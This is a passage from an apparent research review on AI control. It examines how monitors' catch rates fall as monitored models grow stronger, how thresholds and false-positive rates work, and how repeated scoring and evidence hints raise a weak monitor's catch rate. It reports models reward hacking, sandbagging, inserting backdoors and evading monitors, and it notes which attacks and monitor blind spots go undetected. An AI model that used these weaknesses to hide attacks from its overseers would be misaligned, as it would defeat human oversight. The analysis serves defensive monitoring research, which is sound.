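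Nearly all the verifiers caught fewer wrong solutions as the solver became stronger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a newer and much stronger model. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, which were less common among strong solvers. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, a strong solver would miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

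The verifiers also rejected fewer correct solutions from stronger solvers, which makes the fall in the catch rate harder to interpret. If Qwen2.5-72B had rejected 10% of Llama's correct solutions, its d′ for Llama's solutions would be 1.75. It would have the same d′ for Qwen3-32B's solutions if it rejected only 0.3% of the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement on correct solutions as slight, but they also report acceptance approaching 100%, where a slight improvement can offset a large fall in the catch rate. Some of that fall may come from the verifiers becoming more lenient towards polished solutions, whether right or wrong.

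*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested 19 reward models, which are trained to give answers a numerical score, on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B to 500 maths problems. When both Llama models' answers had to pass the same threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models passed more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, which is about what chance would produce.

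This result matches the last row of the table above, where all scores fall together. It is the best evidence here that a new threshold can undo an apparent loss, but it covers only two models from one family. The comparison also allows a 10% FPR and counts how many reward models moved in each direction, not how far. A real loss among the highest-scoring outputs could still appear at a 1% FPR.

A developer can't reset the threshold of a check that only passes or fails. Iyengar also studied HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using its standard tests as the verifier and a more thorough set to determine which programs were wrong. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the share of its wrong programs that passed was 0.97. Selection probably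 explains part of this, because GPT-4o solves most of the problems and the few programs it gets wrong are likely to be near misses.

Similarity between the two models may also explain part of the fall from 68% to 17%, since Alibaba made both the verifier and the stronger solver. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models as verifiers on nine benchmarks. Verifiers that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so their result doesn't show how much similarity between those two models mattered. Similarity can't explain the whole trend, because Zhou and colleagues found it with verifiers from several developers.

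Zhou and colleagues found that using a stronger verifier helped less as the solvers improved. On mathematics, the gap between the catch rates of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B narrowed because both missed more errors from stronger solvers. There may be some errors that a verifier almost never catches. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own chance of being accepted, and assumes that the group with a chance near 100% grows as the solver gets stronger. Asking the same verifier again would catch few of the errors in that group.

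### Legitimate work that the monitor can't follow

Stronger solvers' correct solutions looked less suspicious than weaker solvers' correct solutions to the same problems. But to compare solvers fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured this only on problems that every solver had answered correctly at least once. This excludes problems that only a strong model can solve, where a weak verifier is most likely to have trouble following the solution.

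Their results on problem difficulty are more informative. They divided the problems into four groups by how often the 15 models solved them. Verifiers rejected more correct solutions in the harder groups, while the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. The verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution. In the hard group, 39% of the rejections of correct solutions contained a mistake in the verifier's own working.

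Benign scores are therefore most likely to rise when the new model takes on harder work, which is often why people upgrade. As with refusals and the security team's outputs, a small amount of such work could use up most of a 1% audit budget.

Iyengar found a similar link with difficulty in agents' work on 492 real software issues. A language model, the verifier, estimated the probability that each proposed fix was correct. An issue's average score correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved it, so fixes for hard issues tended to get lower scores. The scores separated correct fixes from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.79 across all issues but 0.75 within a single issue, so some of the verifier's apparent skill came from recognising hard issues. With one threshold for all issues, correct fixes to hard issues would probably cause more than their share of false alarms.

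Even strong models write checks that reject a lot of valid work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether agents had completed their tasks. The programs' false-positive rates, meaning the share of valid solutions they rejected, ranged from 30% to 79% depending on the model that wrote them. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, came first overall. On average, the programs rejected 21% of valid solutions on tasks that involve calling tools and 60% on coding tasks. The benchmark doesn't compare weaker and stronger agents, so it doesn't show whether these rates change as the agent gets stronger.

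If the tasks stay the same, a stronger model may cause fewer false alarms. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming problems, includes a detector that flags programs that pass the visible tests but fail a hidden set. It wrongly flags honest programs that are too slow or miss an unusual case. A stronger model would presumably write fewer of those, so the same detector would have a lower FPR. Whether an upgrade raises or lowers benign scores probably depends mainly on how much harder the new model's tasks are.

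### From honest errors to deliberate attacks

The findings about correct solutions should apply fairly well to monitoring, because legitimate work is the same whether the bad outputs are mistakes or attacks. The need to recalibrate the threshold also applies, because it follows from how thresholds work.

The fall in the catch rate carries over less directly. It is most relevant to sabotage that looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a subtle flaw in a data analysis, because the monitor needs to know what a correct analysis looks like. But a monitor can recognise that an agent is copying API keys to an outside address without being able to do the agent's main task, and a stronger agent still has to copy the keys. For attacks like this, a fall from 68% to 17% may be far too pessimistic.

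Answer-checking studies could also understate how much detection falls when the monitored model is made stronger, because they don't measure a model's ability to evade the monitor. A solver that makes an honest error isn't trying to hide it, but a model that attacks deliberately can choose a moment or method that it expects the monitor to miss, and a stronger model may choose better.

The definition of a benign output also changes. An answer checker should reject every wrong solution, but a sabotage monitor should usually let honest mistakes through. It has to distinguish them from deliberate mistakes that may look identical.

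### Detection of reward hacking by monitored model

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits how a task is graded, is a more direct test because models sometimes do it without being asked. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent runs from 21 models. In 103 of the runs, a model reward hacked unprompted. METR's best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking at a false-positive rate of 5%, which METR estimated was about as many false alarms as its staff could handle during an evaluation.

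METR reports these results for each monitor but not for each monitored model. The 103 runs cover 21 models, or about five runs per model, which is too few for a reliable breakdown. If a monitor caught four out of five, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from 28% to over 99%. MALT also contains many runs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, but METR produced them by prompting a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

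*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each monitored model, although its 3,632 reward-hacking runs came from prompts that asked for reward hacking. GPT-5.4 scored each run from 0 to 1, once with the agent's reasoning and comments and once with only its actions and their results. The table gives the AUC for separating reward-hacking runs from legitimate ones.

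| Monitored model | With reasoning and comments | Actions and results only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The differences between models are small unless the monitor can't see their reasoning and comments. All three were frontier models of the same generation, so the table provides little evidence about how capability affects detection. It does show that models of broadly similar strength can differ in how easily they are detected. Bercovich and colleagues think the models exploit tasks in different styles, some of which are easier to recognise from actions alone.

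Across the three models, removing the reasoning and comments cut the catch rate at 5% FPR from 82% to 44%. But the legitimate runs had exactly the same average score in both conditions, which suggests that they kept their comments. If so, the comparison has the same weakness as reusing an old threshold. Removing the comments from the legitimate runs too might have raised or lowered their scores, which would have changed the catch rate at 5% FPR.

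Two recent findings suggest that stronger models are harder to monitor. In January 2026, METR tested many pairs of agents and monitors, setting each pair's threshold at a 5% false-positive rate, and found that more capable agents tended to go undetected more often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests in which it was instructed to evade monitoring.

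### Other reasons the catch rate can change

A stronger model may attempt different attacks, which can change how many a monitor catches. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained two versions of a 20-billion-parameter model in coding environments that rewarded hacking. The versions differed little in capability, but one had first been trained to follow written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. On software tasks that the models could pass only by cheating, three monitors, each set at a 2% FPR, caught fewer of that version's hacks. Khursheed and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in which tasks each version cheated on, because hacks on some tasks seem harder to spot. A gap between a weak and a strong model could arise for the same reason.

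Comparing the models only on tasks where both attacked would remove this confound. It would also leave out any tasks that only the stronger model can attack, and a developer may care most about those.

A stronger model also succeeds more often, which can lower the catch rate if failed attacks are easier to spot. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failed attacks and 60% of successful ones, whichever model makes them. If the weaker model succeeds in 30% of its attacks, the overall catch rate is 81%. If the stronger model succeeds in 80%, the catch rate is 66%, only because more of its attacks succeed.

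Researchers also differ on what to count. MALT labels a run as reward hacking if the model tried it, whether or not it worked. In *EvilGenie*, some agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs, failed the visible tests anyway and then tried to solve the problem properly. A study that counted only successful cheating would leave those runs out. Reporting separate catch rates for failed and successful attempts would avoid this.

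Some models also write down less of their reasoning, which leaves the monitor with less evidence. METR found that hiding the reasoning made sandbagging noticeably harder to detect but made little difference to catching reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. The reward-hacking result is uncertain because few of those runs had visible reasoning. A drop in the catch rate due to missing reasoning is a real loss for the developer, but it may come from how the model was trained or what its provider reveals, so another model of equal capability might not show it.

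Selection is the hardest confound to remove, because researchers can study only the attacks they find. METR looked for reward hacking through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, then reviewed each case by hand. METR warns that the frequencies in MALT are not base rates. If a stronger model's attacks are subtler, more of them will be missing from the sample, and the rest will be easier to catch.

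Suppose a monitor catches 90% of blatant attacks and 30% of subtle ones, and researchers find 90% of the blatant attacks and 20% of the subtle ones. If a tenth of the weaker model's attacks are subtle and half of the stronger model's are, the true catch rate falls from 84% to 60%. Among the attacks the researchers find, it falls only from 89% to 79%.

Researchers can avoid this by instructing both models to carry out the same attacks, because the researchers then know where every attack is. However, these attacks may be less realistic. METR found that prompting models to reward hack did not work very well, and many of its prompted sandbagging runs were obvious.

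## Predicting detection from both models' capabilities

To predict a monitor's catch rate on a new model before collecting any attacks, a developer needs a measure of each model's capability and a rule that converts the two measures into a probability of detection. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) proposed such a rule and fitted it to four games in which one language model oversees another.

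### What the gap is measured in

Parameter counts are easy to compare within one family of models but, as the Llama and Mistral monitors showed, a poor guide across families.

Benchmark scores are more direct, but the same difference in score doesn't represent the same difference in ability at every level. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while a rise from 85% to 95% multiplies them by 3.4. A benchmark also can't distinguish between two models that both score close to 100%.

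A combined index avoids some of these problems. The research organisation Epoch AI explains its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test. A rescaled version of the result is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method belongs to item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams. In the theory's simplest form, the Rasch model,

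chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability. A 20-point gap is therefore the distance between those two models, but it doesn't correspond to any particular difference in what they can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The time horizon is easier to interpret, but the index can combine more benchmarks.

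Elo ratings, which come from chess, are based on head-to-head results. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' replies and vote for the reply they prefer. A model's Arena rating therefore depends on the style of its replies as well as its ability.

Different capability scales tend to rank models similarly. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent results from many benchmarks, fitted a Rasch model to its own data. Its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's.

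Converting distances from one scale to another is harder. *Frontier Lag* matched percentiles in its sample of papers to set equivalent cut-offs on three scales. By that method, 12 points on Epoch's index corresponded to about 95 Arena points and to 5 points on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. If the conversion were proportional, a gap of 400 Arena points would be about 51 points on Epoch's index, or two and a half times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. That estimate is very rough, but it shows that 400 points is a large gap.

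### General capability and monitoring skill

All these scales measure how well a model does tasks, but a monitor's job is to judge another model's work. Theoretical work on oversight often simplifies the relationship between these abilities. For example, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that the same increasing function converts capability into accuracy for a judge and for the models that advise it.

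A model's skill at a task is an imperfect guide to its skill at monitoring. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), three small models checked other models' reasoning on maths problems. The table compares how many problems each monitor could solve alone with its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong solutions it rejected and the share of correct ones it accepted. Random guessing gives 50%.

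| Monitor | Problems solved alone | Balanced accuracy, natural errors | Balanced accuracy, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 21% | 79% | 87% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21% | 70% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 50% | 40% |

The three models solved almost the same share of problems, but two were useful monitors and the third was no better than chance. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, OLMo solved the most (33%), but all three monitors were close to chance. The models' scores were low throughout, so the scores may not reflect differences in ability well. Still, the results show that a model can sometimes check work it could not have produced.

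*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) compared nine monitors, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each had to decide whether an assistant had given a customer a detail from someone else's record. In the easiest version, the detail was the wrong kind of information, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the monitors' balanced accuracy averaged only 61%.

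The monitors fell short of a perfect score by 30 to 49 points, and the shortfall was almost unrelated to their general capability (rank correlation 0.15). With nine models, Xu could have detected only a strong relation. Telling the monitors what to check removed about three-fifths of the shortfall, so much of it came from their not using abilities they already had.

General capability still matters, since the larger Qwen3.5 models were much better action monitors than the smaller ones. Capability probably limits what a monitor can detect, while the prompt and training affect how much of that it detects.

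### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

Engels and colleagues allow for this difference by giving every model two ratings in each game, one as the overseer and one as the model being overseen. They begin with a win-rate matrix, in which each row is an overseer, each column is an overseen model, and each entry is the share of games the overseer won. They then find the ratings that make the observed results most likely under the standard Elo formula:

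p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here p is the overseer's chance of winning, E_G is its rating in the game and E_H is the overseen model's rating. Equal ratings give 50%. If the overseen model is 400 points ahead, the overseer's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. If the overseer is 400 points ahead, its chance is 91%. Every 400 points changes the odds by a factor of ten. (The Rasch model has the same form, and 400 Elo points equal 2.3 points on its scale.)

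With ten models, the formula reduces 100 win rates to 20 ratings. This requires each win rate to depend only on the difference between two ratings. Suppose overseer A beats model X in 76% of games and model Y in 50%, and overseer B beats X in 50%. The formula then predicts that B beats Y in 24%. If B were unusually good at catching Y, no ratings could fit all four win rates. Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favour models like themselves suggests that such exceptions occur.

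The next step links a model's general capability, g, to its rating in the game. Engels and colleagues use its Arena rating for g and assume a line with a plateau at each end:

- For g below g₁, the rating stays at E₁, because the model can't play the game properly.
- For g between g₁ and g₂, the rating is E₁ + α(g − g₁), where α = (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁).
- For g above g₂, the rating stays at E₂, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

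Engels and colleagues tested this shape by having models write programs to play a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. For both players, ratings in the game were flat among weak models, rose among stronger ones and then flattened again. A few models lay well off the curve, which they attribute to Arena ratings rewarding replies that people like.

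Most games won't show both plateaus over the range of models tested, so the researchers compare versions of the line with zero, one or two plateaus. They choose between them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

On the sloping part, let m_G and m_H be the slopes for the overseer and the overseen model. If the two lines cross at a general rating of c, the difference between the two models' ratings in the game, or task gap, is

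E_H − E_G = m_H(g_H − c) − m_G(g_G − c)

The general gap alone determines the result only if the two slopes are equal. Suppose the monitor's slope m_G is 0.5, the overseen model's slope m_H is 1, and the lines cross at a general rating of 1300. A monitor rated 1200 overseeing a model rated 1400 then trails it by 150 points on the task and wins 30% of the time. If the developer upgrades both models by 400 points, the general gap is still 200, but the task gap grows to 350 and the monitor wins only 12% of the time.

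### Results from four oversight games

Engels and colleagues applied the model to four games:

| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's rating as general capability rises | Overseen model's rating as general capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five copies try to find one hidden opponent | Rises, with the steeper slope | Rises |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | About flat |
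| Backdoor Code | Judge whether altered code contains a hidden fault | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Plan how to contain an AI in a role-played scenario | Rises | About flat |

They then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a model 400 Arena points stronger, using intermediate overseers where these helped. The estimates in the revised paper were 13.5% for Mafia, 51.7% for Debate, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Those in the first version were similar, from 9.8% for Wargames to 51.4% for Debate.

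These figures are extrapolations. The models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no overseer in the experiments faced a model more than 274 points stronger. The estimates assume that the lines keep their slopes beyond that range. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would pick the right debater half the time. The main Debate results also came from only 20 questions. On three of four question sets, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters gained little, although the results on one of the three were noisy. On the fourth, ratings stayed mostly flat as judges or debaters got stronger.

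Debate and Wargames have similar slopes but very different success rates, so slopes alone don't predict how well oversight works. In Wargames, the overseer started at a large disadvantage, and the overseen model often won. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided the winner. Engels and colleagues warn that describing an escape in a role-play is very different from carrying one out, so the 9.4% success rate is weak evidence about real containment.

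Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to monitoring. The overseen model had up to five attempts at each of 225 programming problems to produce a working attack. If it failed, the overseer won without having to detect anything. The slope is steep because stronger models produced more working attacks and so won more often. A given overseer was no more likely to miss a working attack from a stronger model than one from a weaker model.

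Let v be the share of problems on which the model produces a working attack, and c the share of those attacks that the overseer flags. Then

overseer's win rate = 1 − v(1 − c)

Suppose the overseer always flags half of the working attacks. If v rises from 20% to 60%, the overseer's win rate falls from 90% to 70%. The Elo formula converts that drop into a gain of about 235 points for the overseen model, even though its attacks are no harder to detect. A developer should still worry, because the share of attempts that succeed unseen has tripled from 10% to 30%.

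This seems to conflict with the finding that verifiers miss more wrong answers from stronger solvers. The attacks in the game were mostly simple enough that a human reviewer would usually notice them, so stronger models may have had little room to hide them better. Engels and colleagues also prompted models to deceive instead of training them to, which could understate how well a determined model would deceive.

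### Chains of overseers

When the capability gap is too wide for one overseer, a developer could use a chain of them. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, which then oversees an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

They place the intermediate models at equal intervals of general capability and require every step to succeed. Let Δ be the general gap between the first overseer and the final model, D the task gap between them, and n the number of steps. If both slopes are 1, the overseen model leads by D − Δ + Δ/n at every step, so

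chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − Δ + Δ/n)/400))]ⁿ

The table shows results for a general gap of 400. A negative task gap means the first overseer is already stronger than the final model at this game.

| Task gap | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| −400 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

With a task gap of 400, two steps reduce the overseen model's lead from 400 points to 200. The overseer wins each step 24% of the time and both steps 6% of the time. With a task gap of 0, two steps give the overseer a 200-point lead at each step. It wins each step 76% of the time and both steps 58% of the time. With four steps, the overseer wins each step 85% of the time but wins all four only 52% of the time.

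In the first row, equally capable models are evenly matched, so even a tiny step gives the overseer less than a 50% chance, and each extra step makes the chain more likely to fail. In the second row, the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and shorter steps let it keep more of that advantage. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when the general and task gaps are equal, and their calculations show the same when the task gap is larger. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln 10/400, where Δ is the general gap. This gives 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 5.8 for a gap of 1,000.

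A chain therefore can't make a kind of oversight work if it already fails between equally capable models. In Backdoor Code, where the overseen model's slope is steeper, two steps were best over a limited range of capability gaps, and one step was best at larger gaps. In the other three games, the best number of steps kept increasing as the gap grew.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent. If each of two steps has a 76% chance of success, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 52%, if the two overseers never fail in the same situation, to 76%, if they always fail together.

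A more basic difficulty is that catching an attack shows that the model attacked, which gives a developer little reason to make that model the next overseer. A model that loses one game might also win the next. To justify a chain of overseers, a developer would need evidence that each model is trustworthy before relying on its judgments. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they acknowledge that their games don't extend directly to several.

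### Why a win rate is not a catch rate

In Backdoor Code, the overseer judged only code that the other model had altered, so an overseer that flagged everything would have won every game. The win rate therefore doesn't measure how well an overseer would perform when reviewers can read only 1% of benign outputs.

Two overseers with the same win rate on working attacks can have different catch rates at a low FPR. Suppose both flag 76% of working attacks. Under the equal-variance normal model, an overseer that also flags 40% of benign code would catch about 9% of attacks at a 1% FPR, and one that flags only 5% of benign code would catch 51%.

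This problem would go away if each game instead had the monitor score one attack and one benign output from the same monitored model, with a win if the attack gets the higher score. Flagging everything would no longer help, because giving both outputs the same score counts as only half a win. The win rate over many such games is the AUC, which the equal-variance normal model converts to a d′ and an estimated catch rate.

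| Monitor's lead in Elo points | Win rate (AUC) | d′ | Catch rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 200 | 76% | 1.0 | 9% |
| 400 | 91% | 1.9 | 33% |
| 600 | 97% | 2.6 | 62% |
| 800 | 99% | 3.3 | 83% |

A monitor that wins ten of these games for every one it loses would catch only a third of attacks at a 1% FPR. To catch three-quarters, it would need a lead of about 700 points.

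The Elo formula also fits this game badly when the monitored model is far ahead. It predicts that the monitor's win rate keeps falling towards zero, but a monitor that guesses at random would still win half the time. A monitor would do worse than that only if the attacks systematically misled it. It may be better to model d′ directly, as the monitor's skill minus the monitored model's skill at avoiding detection, with a minimum of zero.

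### Data that would connect the two models

To fit such a model, researchers would need attacks and benign outputs from many monitored models, with graded scores from many monitors. Ten monitored models, each supplying 1,000 benign outputs and 200 working attacks, would produce 12,000 outputs. If ten monitors scored every output, there would be 120,000 scores covering 100 monitor-model pairs. Researchers could set a separate threshold for each pair and report the catch rate at a 1% FPR, but 1,000 benign outputs per pair would leave the true FPR uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

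The benign outputs have to come from each monitored model, because the scores that monitors give benign outputs may also change with the model's capability. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), monitors that read a model's reasoning tended to flag more accurate models more often. The paper attributes this to monitors being over-sensitive to local details of the reasoning. A win-rate matrix built only from attacks would miss this effect.

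Existing studies contain parts of such a dataset. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on eight models that the researchers had trained to reward hack on maths problems. Larger monitors did better in every case, though the 72-billion-parameter monitor was only slightly better than the 14-billion one. Stronger hacking models were harder to detect, which the paper attributes to better-written reasoning.

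Those 24 pairs support the general idea that detection depends on both models. But the study reports F1 scores, which can't be converted to catch rates at a fixed FPR without more information. Its benign examples also came from separate models that had not learned to hack, so a monitor might have been responding to other differences between those models and the ones that had. METR's January 2026 tests set a threshold for each pair at a 5% FPR, which is closer to what the normal model requires.

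Later work has not established whether the ratings from the four games can be replicated. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites the result that Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but it is not a replication, because it studies debate as a way of producing training rewards and uses a different format.

Researchers could test the prediction by leaving the strongest monitored models out of the fit and then predicting how often monitors catch them. They should repeat the fit with Epoch's index in place of Arena ratings, because a relationship that is linear on one scale may be curved on another. If the two fits predicted very different catch rates for the omitted models, a developer could not rely on either to predict how well today's monitor would catch the next model.

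## Raising a weaker monitor's catch rate

When a monitor catches too few attacks and cost or trust rules out a stronger model, the developer can try to improve the weaker one's catch rate. At a fixed FPR, a change catches more attacks only if it raises attack scores relative to the highest benign scores or reduces the random scatter in both, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't help.

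### Averaging repeated scores

A language model often gives the same output different scores on different tries. A benign output that usually scores 5 may score 8 and use up a review, and an attack that usually scores 8 may score 5 and escape review. Averaging several scores removes some of this noise.

Let Δ be the distance between the mean attack score and the mean benign score. Scores vary around each mean for two reasons. Some outputs look more suspicious to the monitor than others (variance σ_b²), and repeated scores of the same output differ (variance σ_w²). Averaging k scores leaves Δ and σ_b² unchanged. If the repeats are independent, it divides σ_w² by k, so

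d′ = Δ / √(σ_b² + σ_w²/k)

The table uses Δ = 2 and sets both variances to 0.5.

| Scores averaged | d′ | AUC | Catch rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 2 | 2.31 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 5 | 2.58 | 0.97 | 60% |
| 10 | 2.70 | 0.97 | 64% |
| No limit | 2.83 | 0.98 | 69% |

The second score adds 12 percentage points to the catch rate, while all the scores after the tenth together add only 5. The monitor consistently misjudges the remaining 31% of attacks, so scoring them again doesn't help. If noise made up only a tenth of the variance, repeated scoring could catch at most 41% of attacks. A developer can estimate noise's share of the variance by scoring a few hundred outputs several times each before paying for repeats on all traffic.

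The threshold has to change too. Averaging five scores narrows the spread of benign scores, so at the old threshold the false-positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.13% and the catch rate from 37% to 34%.

*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) measured the gain from repeated scoring with three inexpensive monitors on 200 attacks and 200 benign runs. Each monitor selected evidence from a run once, then scored that evidence repeatedly on a scale from 0 to 100.

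| Monitor | AUC, one score | AUC, five scores | Catch rate at 5% FPR, one score | Catch rate at 5% FPR, five scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 0.70 | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.81 | 0.84 | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.81 | 0.86 | 51% | 60% |

All three models improved, but the size of each gain is uncertain because the threshold depends on only ten benign runs. Applying the formula backwards from the AUCs suggests that noise accounts for about a quarter of the variance for the two OpenAI models and about two-fifths for Qwen. If that rough estimate is right, GPT-4.1-mini's AUC would not rise above about 0.71 however many repeats were run.

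Asking a monitor for a graded score works much better than averaging its yes-or-no answers. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using the average catch rate over FPRs from 0 to 20%, a form of partial AUC on which chance scores 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 27% with one yes-or-no answer, 50% with the mean of five, and 91% with a single score from 1 to 10. The mean of five yes-or-no answers has only six possible values, so many outputs tie.

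Averaging scores from different monitors can raise the catch rate more than averaging repeated scores from one monitor, because part of σ_b² is specific to each monitor. Suppose half of it is, and five equally good monitors give one score each. The variance of their mean is then 0.25 + (0.25 + 0.5)/5 = 0.4, so d′ is 3.16 and the catch rate is 80%, compared with 60% for five scores from one monitor. This works only if the monitors make different mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar ones.

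### Finding the evidence before scoring it

In a long run, a monitor has to find the few steps that matter and judge them. Extract-and-evaluate monitoring splits this work into two passes. An extractor reads the whole run and selects the steps most relevant to whether the run is suspicious. An evaluator then reads only those steps and the user's task, and scores the run. In the version Ben-Levi and colleagues used, the extractor selects at least ten steps from every run, or all of them if there are fewer than ten.

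Attack scores should rise because the evaluator doesn't have to pick out the important steps from routine work. Benign scores may also rise, because the evaluator may see the oddest steps of a harmless run without much of their context. The catch rate at a fixed FPR improves only if attack scores rise more than the highest benign scores do.

The evaluator also can't judge a step it never sees, and weak extractors often left out the attack. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried to fix this by adding hints to the run from three kinds of analysis:

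- A graph links steps that involve the same file or other resource, such as one step that writes a file and a later one that runs it.
- Conventional security scanners mark patterns such as exposed passwords or changes to a firewall.
- A language model reads only the user's task and lists what it permits. A fixed program then compares the agent's actions with that list and marks anything the task didn't authorise.

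The extractor sees a hint beside each step, and the evaluator sees the hints for the steps it receives. The next table gives the share of attacks for which the extractor selected the step containing the attack.

| Monitor | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 65% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67% | 91% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93% | 97% |
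| Qwen3.6-Flash | 94% | 97% |

The main test used 1,037 attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 during system-administration tasks and 620 benign runs. The six monitors did not see the agent's reasoning. Hints raised every monitor's AUC, by up to 0.21 for the two weakest and up to 0.07 for the more capable ones. At a 5% FPR, hints raised the catch rate by up to 19 percentage points among the weakest monitors and up to 8 among the stronger ones. Five of the six monitors had their highest catch rate with hints. The sixth caught more attacks at that FPR without hints, even though hints raised its AUC.

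Even with hints, the best catch rate at 5% FPR was 52%, from Qwen3.6-Flash. If benign and attack scores are each normally distributed, its catch rate at 1% FPR would be between about 26% and 36%, depending on how much more attack scores vary than benign ones. A direct measurement would be unreliable, because only about six of the 620 benign runs would score above the 1% FPR threshold.

To see what the hints fixed, Ben-Levi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to classify 1,200 attacks that the monitors missed without hints. In about half, the monitor hadn't noticed the attack. In most of the others, it had described the harmful action but then accepted an innocent explanation or given a score below the threshold. Hints turned about a quarter of the misses into catches. With hints, the monitors rarely failed to notice an attack, and nearly all the remaining misses were errors of judgment.

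The researchers also tried hints that described how the agent might be misleading the monitor. Hints in a sceptical tone raised GPT-5.4-mini's catch rate at 5% FPR from 43% to 60%. With GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest monitor, they raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.71 but lowered the catch rate from 18% to 14%. Hints in a neutral tone raised its catch rate to 31%. These figures come from the same 200 benign runs, so the small drop may be chance. The sceptical tone may also have led GPT-4.1-mini to give higher suspicion scores to the oddest benign runs as well as to the attacks, which a developer who looked only at AUC would have missed.

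Hints require little extra computation. They add 16–19% to the text the monitors read, plus a short extra call to list what the task permits. It is less clear how well they would work in other settings. The researchers developed the rules and prompts on separate runs of the same kind of system administration work, with attacks from the same benchmark, and about 90% of the test attacks had a hint that identified them. In work such as data analysis, where a harmful step may not touch a password or a firewall, the scanners would probably find less. An agent that knew the rules might also avoid triggering them.

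### Tuning a monitor on invented attacks

A developer can also use labelled examples to choose the monitor's prompt or to train the monitor itself. The word-count classifier for false success showed how well this can work for a known failure. The developer has to invent the examples for attacks that nobody has seen.

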